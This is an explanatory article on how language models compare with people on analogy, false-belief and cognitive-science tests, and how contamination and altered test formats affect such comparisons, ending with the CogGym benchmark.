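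The scoring also needs care, because a letter-string problem can have more than one sensible answer. If a b c d becomes a b c e, someone asked to change i j k l in the same way could decide that the rule is to replace the last letter with e, and answer i j k e. In a sample of wrong answers to simple letter-string problems, Lewis and Mitchell found that 39% of people's answers followed an alternative rule like this, compared with 22% of GPT-4's and 6% of GPT-3's. In Webb's experiment with code, GPT-4 got none of the 20 problems that asked it to repair a faulty sequence right, but 16 of its answers followed another valid rule.

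### Moving the blank

The longer study also tested the Digit Matrices, Webb's best evidence, with 301 people. One variant put the missing cell anywhere in the grid instead of always at the bottom right, and another replaced the digits with symbols.

| | Original matrices | Blank moved | Symbols for digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 71.5% | 77.1% | 70.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 81.3% | 48.0% | 79.0% |
| GPT-4 | 81.0% | 47.7% | 79.2% |

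Both models beat people on the original test, as GPT-3 had. When the blank moved, GPT-4 lost 33.3 points while people gained 5.6. Subtracting the human change gives

(81.0 − 47.7) − (71.5 − 77.1) = 38.9 points.

The original layout is a more likely explanation for this gap than memory of particular matrices. A remembered answer would be no use once symbols had replaced the digits, yet that change lowered the models' scores by only about 2 points. The original layout put the blank in the last cell, so a model could answer by continuing the text, as it was trained to do in pretraining. When the blank is in the middle, the model also has to use the cells that come after it.

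Lewis and Mitchell also checked whether the models understood this task by asking them to locate the blank in a simple grid. GPT-4 found it in all nine positions and GPT-3.5 in six. GPT-4's low score therefore doesn't seem to come from misunderstanding the layout.

So Webb's team was right that new questions protected the matrices from contamination, but this did not show that the skill was general.

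Other variants were less informative. On letter strings that combined several changes, such as reversed order and extra letters, people's accuracy fell to 26–36%, and the gap between people and models narrowed. If most people fail a test with the ordinary alphabet, it is of little use for measuring who can cope with an unfamiliar one.

GPT-4 solved all 18 story analogies when the correct story came first but only 13 when it came second. About 240 people took the same test and scored 78% in either order. Rewording the correct story lowered GPT-4's score by 14 points and people's by 8, but with so few stories, the difference between those drops could easily be chance.

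Children may also handle unfamiliar symbols better than these models. *Can Large Language Models generalize analogy solving like children can?* (2024) compared children, adults and models on letter-string analogies, and found that people could transfer the rule to unfamiliar symbols while the models did not.

### What newer models do

All these models answered with little or no written reasoning, except GPT-4 with code and one version that Webb's team let think step by step. That version improved but still did worse than people. Newer models routinely work through a problem before they answer, so they can list the letters and count through them.

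*Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models* (Long, Xu and Parhi, 2026) tested five recent models on Webb's version of the scrambled-alphabet test. Each score comes from 600 problems.

| | Gap of one | Gap of two |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high effort | 99.2% | 97.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 90.5% | 85.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 80.7% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 64.3% | 62.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.7% | 29.5% |
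| People, in Webb's study | | 51.5% |

The best models now do far better than the people in Webb's study, and GPT-5.4 makes almost no mistakes. It is no longer true that language models in general fail when the alphabet changes, though GLM-5.3, also a recent model, still has this weakness.

It is less clear how much practice contributed to the high scores. The alphabet and the problems have been public since 2023, so a model may have trained on them or on puzzles made from the same templates. GPT-5.4 seems unlikely to have reached its score simply by recalling hundreds of answers, but Long and colleagues used only the alphabet that was already online. They could easily have made a new one, since 26 letters can be ordered in about 4 × 10²⁶ ways.

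They also did not test any people. The 51.5% comes from online volunteers who were paid $3 for a task of up to ten minutes, while Lewis and Mitchell's participants were paid $7 and averaged 75% on a different mixture of problems. GPT-5.4 scored well above both figures, and Qwen's 63% falls between them.

The better studies in this dispute were inexpensive. Lewis and Mitchell paid the 263 participants in their letter-string study about $1,800 in total, before the recruiting site's fees. They checked comprehension with a few extra prompts and generated the new problems with a short program. These methods were enough to distinguish between explanations that had all fitted GPT-3's original score.

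### Changing a false-belief story

Stories about mistaken beliefs are harder to alter than an alphabet, because a small change can reverse the right answer. In a common version, someone finds a closed bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". She can't see inside, so she should expect chocolate.

Michal Kosinski of Stanford University tested models on 40 new stories of this general kind. In *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks* (2024), he paired each story with similar ones in which the character knew the truth, and also reversed the details. A model got credit for a task only if it answered every version correctly, so one that had only learned to answer "she is mistaken" would have failed. GPT-4 succeeded on 75% of the tasks, about the level of six-year-olds in earlier research.

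In *Large language models fail on trivial alterations to theory-of-mind tasks* (2023), Tomer Ullman of Harvard changed small details of the tasks. In one version, the bag of popcorn was transparent, so the character could see what was inside. GPT-3.5 still predicted that she would expect chocolate. The model seems to have given the answer to the familiar version, in which she can't see the popcorn.

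Ullman's examples are persuasive because the right answers look obvious, but he did not test people on them. A hurried reader might also miss the word "transparent". Asking the model directly whether the character can see into the bag would show whether it had missed the detail or failed to work out what followed from it.

Later work added human controls. In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (2024), James Strachan and colleagues tested people and models on published false-belief stories and on new ones with the same logic. People and GPT-4 answered nearly all of them correctly. Because the new stories had different names and objects, models could not have answered by recalling a particular story, but they could still have relied on the familiar plot. Only a change like Ullman's tests whether a model can answer correctly when the plot changes.

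### Questionnaires and human choices

Contamination can spoil personality questionnaires even though they have no right answers to leak. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) examined 21 models and four questionnaires. It measured whether a model could reproduce the items, score them, and choose answers that produced a requested score. It found strong contamination for two popular questionnaires, the Big Five Inventory of personality and the Portrait Values Questionnaire.

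If a model can reproduce a questionnaire's items, that is good evidence that it saw them in training. Its ability to produce a requested score is weaker evidence, because people can often do this without having seen the questionnaire. Someone asked to appear outgoing, for example, will agree that she is talkative. But a model that can identify what each item measures may answer as a particular character would, so its scores are a poor guide to how it will behave elsewhere.

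Contamination can also affect models trained to predict human behaviour. Marcel Binz and colleagues built Centaur by further training a Llama model on millions of choices that people had made in psychology experiments. If the original Llama's training data had included those experiments, Centaur's predictions would look better than they are. The team checked for this with LogProber, which looks for text that a model can predict well from early on, and found no sign of contamination.

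The LogProber result makes it unlikely that the training data contained verbatim copies. But Binz's team had rewritten the experiments as plain-English transcripts, while published data usually consist of tables and code. LogProber's developers haven't tested it on reworded material, so it could fail to detect that a model had seen the same data in another form.

### Comparing models and people across 258 experiments

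The studies above each cover one kind of test, but *COGGYM* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared 50 models with people on 258 experiments from 100 published papers. The experiments cover everyday reasoning about physical events, causes, other people's minds and moral blame. Of these, 91 use text, 82 images and 85 video.

Most of the questions have no official answer, such as how much someone is to blame for an accident. CogGym therefore measures how closely a model's average answers follow people's. For each experiment, the researchers calculate the correlation between the two sets of averages and square it. The result, R², is 1 if the averages lie exactly on a straight line and 0 if they are unrelated. (A model that gave every driver 10 more points of blame than people did would still get 1, because R² ignores a constant difference.)

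People don't agree perfectly with each other, so the researchers also estimated how well one group of people matches another. They split each experiment's participants into random halves and calculated the correlation r between the halves. Averages from half a group are noisier than averages from the whole group, which they corrected for with the formula

corrected r = 2r ÷ (1 + r).

If the halves correlate at 0.93, the corrected value is 0.96, and its square is 0.93. The average for the text experiments is also 0.93.

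| R² with human averages | Text | Images | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.43 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.55 | 0.45 | |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.51 | 0.47 | |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.48 | | |
| Centaur | 0.42 | | |
| Random answers | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro matched people most closely on all three kinds of experiment but remained far below the human figures. The newest models in the study date from April 2026. Over the two years the study covers, models' match to people improved much more slowly than their performance on tests of mathematics, science and programming.

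Centaur scored no higher than the ordinary chat version of the same Llama model. Its extra training on human choices evidently didn't help it predict these judgments, which come largely from other kinds of experiment.

### Were the experiments reliable?

A poor fit could mean that the original human data were unreliable, or that the experiment had changed when the researchers converted it for models. To reduce the risk of such changes, Wu and colleagues wrote one specification for each experiment. Software used it to produce a web page for people and a prompt for models, with closely matched instructions, questions and response options. The researchers also compared each converted experiment with the original and asked the original authors to review it.

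They also reran 15 randomly chosen experiments, collecting 521 new sets of responses. The new human averages fitted the original ones with a mean R² of 0.84. Gemini's answers fitted them with a mean of 0.62. Most of the original patterns had therefore survived both time and the conversion.

The results behind the averages varied a lot between experiments. Gemini fitted the original data slightly better than the new participants did in three of the 15 experiments. In two of the video experiments it reached only 0.15 and 0.21, while the new participants reached 0.82 and 0.92. Most of the new groups had only about 30 people, so chance differences between participants probably lowered the human figure a little.

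Rerunning a test with people can't show that a model understood the task. Some low scores on video tests may reflect trouble seeing what happened rather than reasoning about it. In an image experiment that involved recognising an object under a cloth, 97% of 29 people chose the bicycle, while Gemini and GPT-5.2 chose the table every time. A separate question about the visible shape would help show whether the models failed at seeing or at reasoning.

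Other differences can't be explained by trouble reading images, because they appear in text-only tests. In one experiment, people and models were given the numbers 15, 39 and 35 and asked whether the unknown program that produced them was likely to produce 41. Only 18% of people thought so, while the models answered yes on every run, because all the numbers are odd. People seem to have considered the range of the numbers as well as the rule. But only 11 people answered this item, and the researchers picked it as an extreme case, so it doesn't show how common such differences are.

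Only 11 of the 258 experiments reported accuracy. In those, better reasoning is unlikely to explain why the models differed from people. People averaged 79% and Gemini 73%, a difference small enough to be chance, and Gemini tended to fit people better where its accuracy compared well with theirs. These results don't rule out better reasoning as an explanation for differences on questions without a right answer.

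### Did the models recognise the experiments?

The experiments all come from published papers, so Wu and colleagues checked whether models could identify them. They removed the identifying details from 175 text and image experiments and asked models without internet access for the title of each source paper. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the exact title for 29 experiments (17%), Gemini 3 Flash for 18, and Claude Opus 4.7 for five.

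The researchers then tested whether the models fitted the human data better when their guessed titles were closer to the real ones. The correlations were between 0.10 and 0.12 for the three models, and none was statistically significant, so recognising the paper was not reliably associated with a better fit.

This is reassuring but fairly weak evidence. With that many experiments and a measured correlation of 0.11, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from slightly below zero to about 0.26. Recalling a paper's title is also a poor proxy for having seen its table of average human responses, which would help a model most. A model could reproduce the title but not the data, or have trained on the data without being able to name the paper.

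Still, contamination can't easily explain CogGym's main result. Seeing the human averages should have raised the models' fit, yet even the best model stayed far below people. Leaked data would matter much more if a future model's fit reached 0.9. Researchers would then need experiments whose results had never been online, and CogGym's format would make these easy to run. A laboratory could collect the human responses, test the models on the same day and publish both sets of results afterwards.
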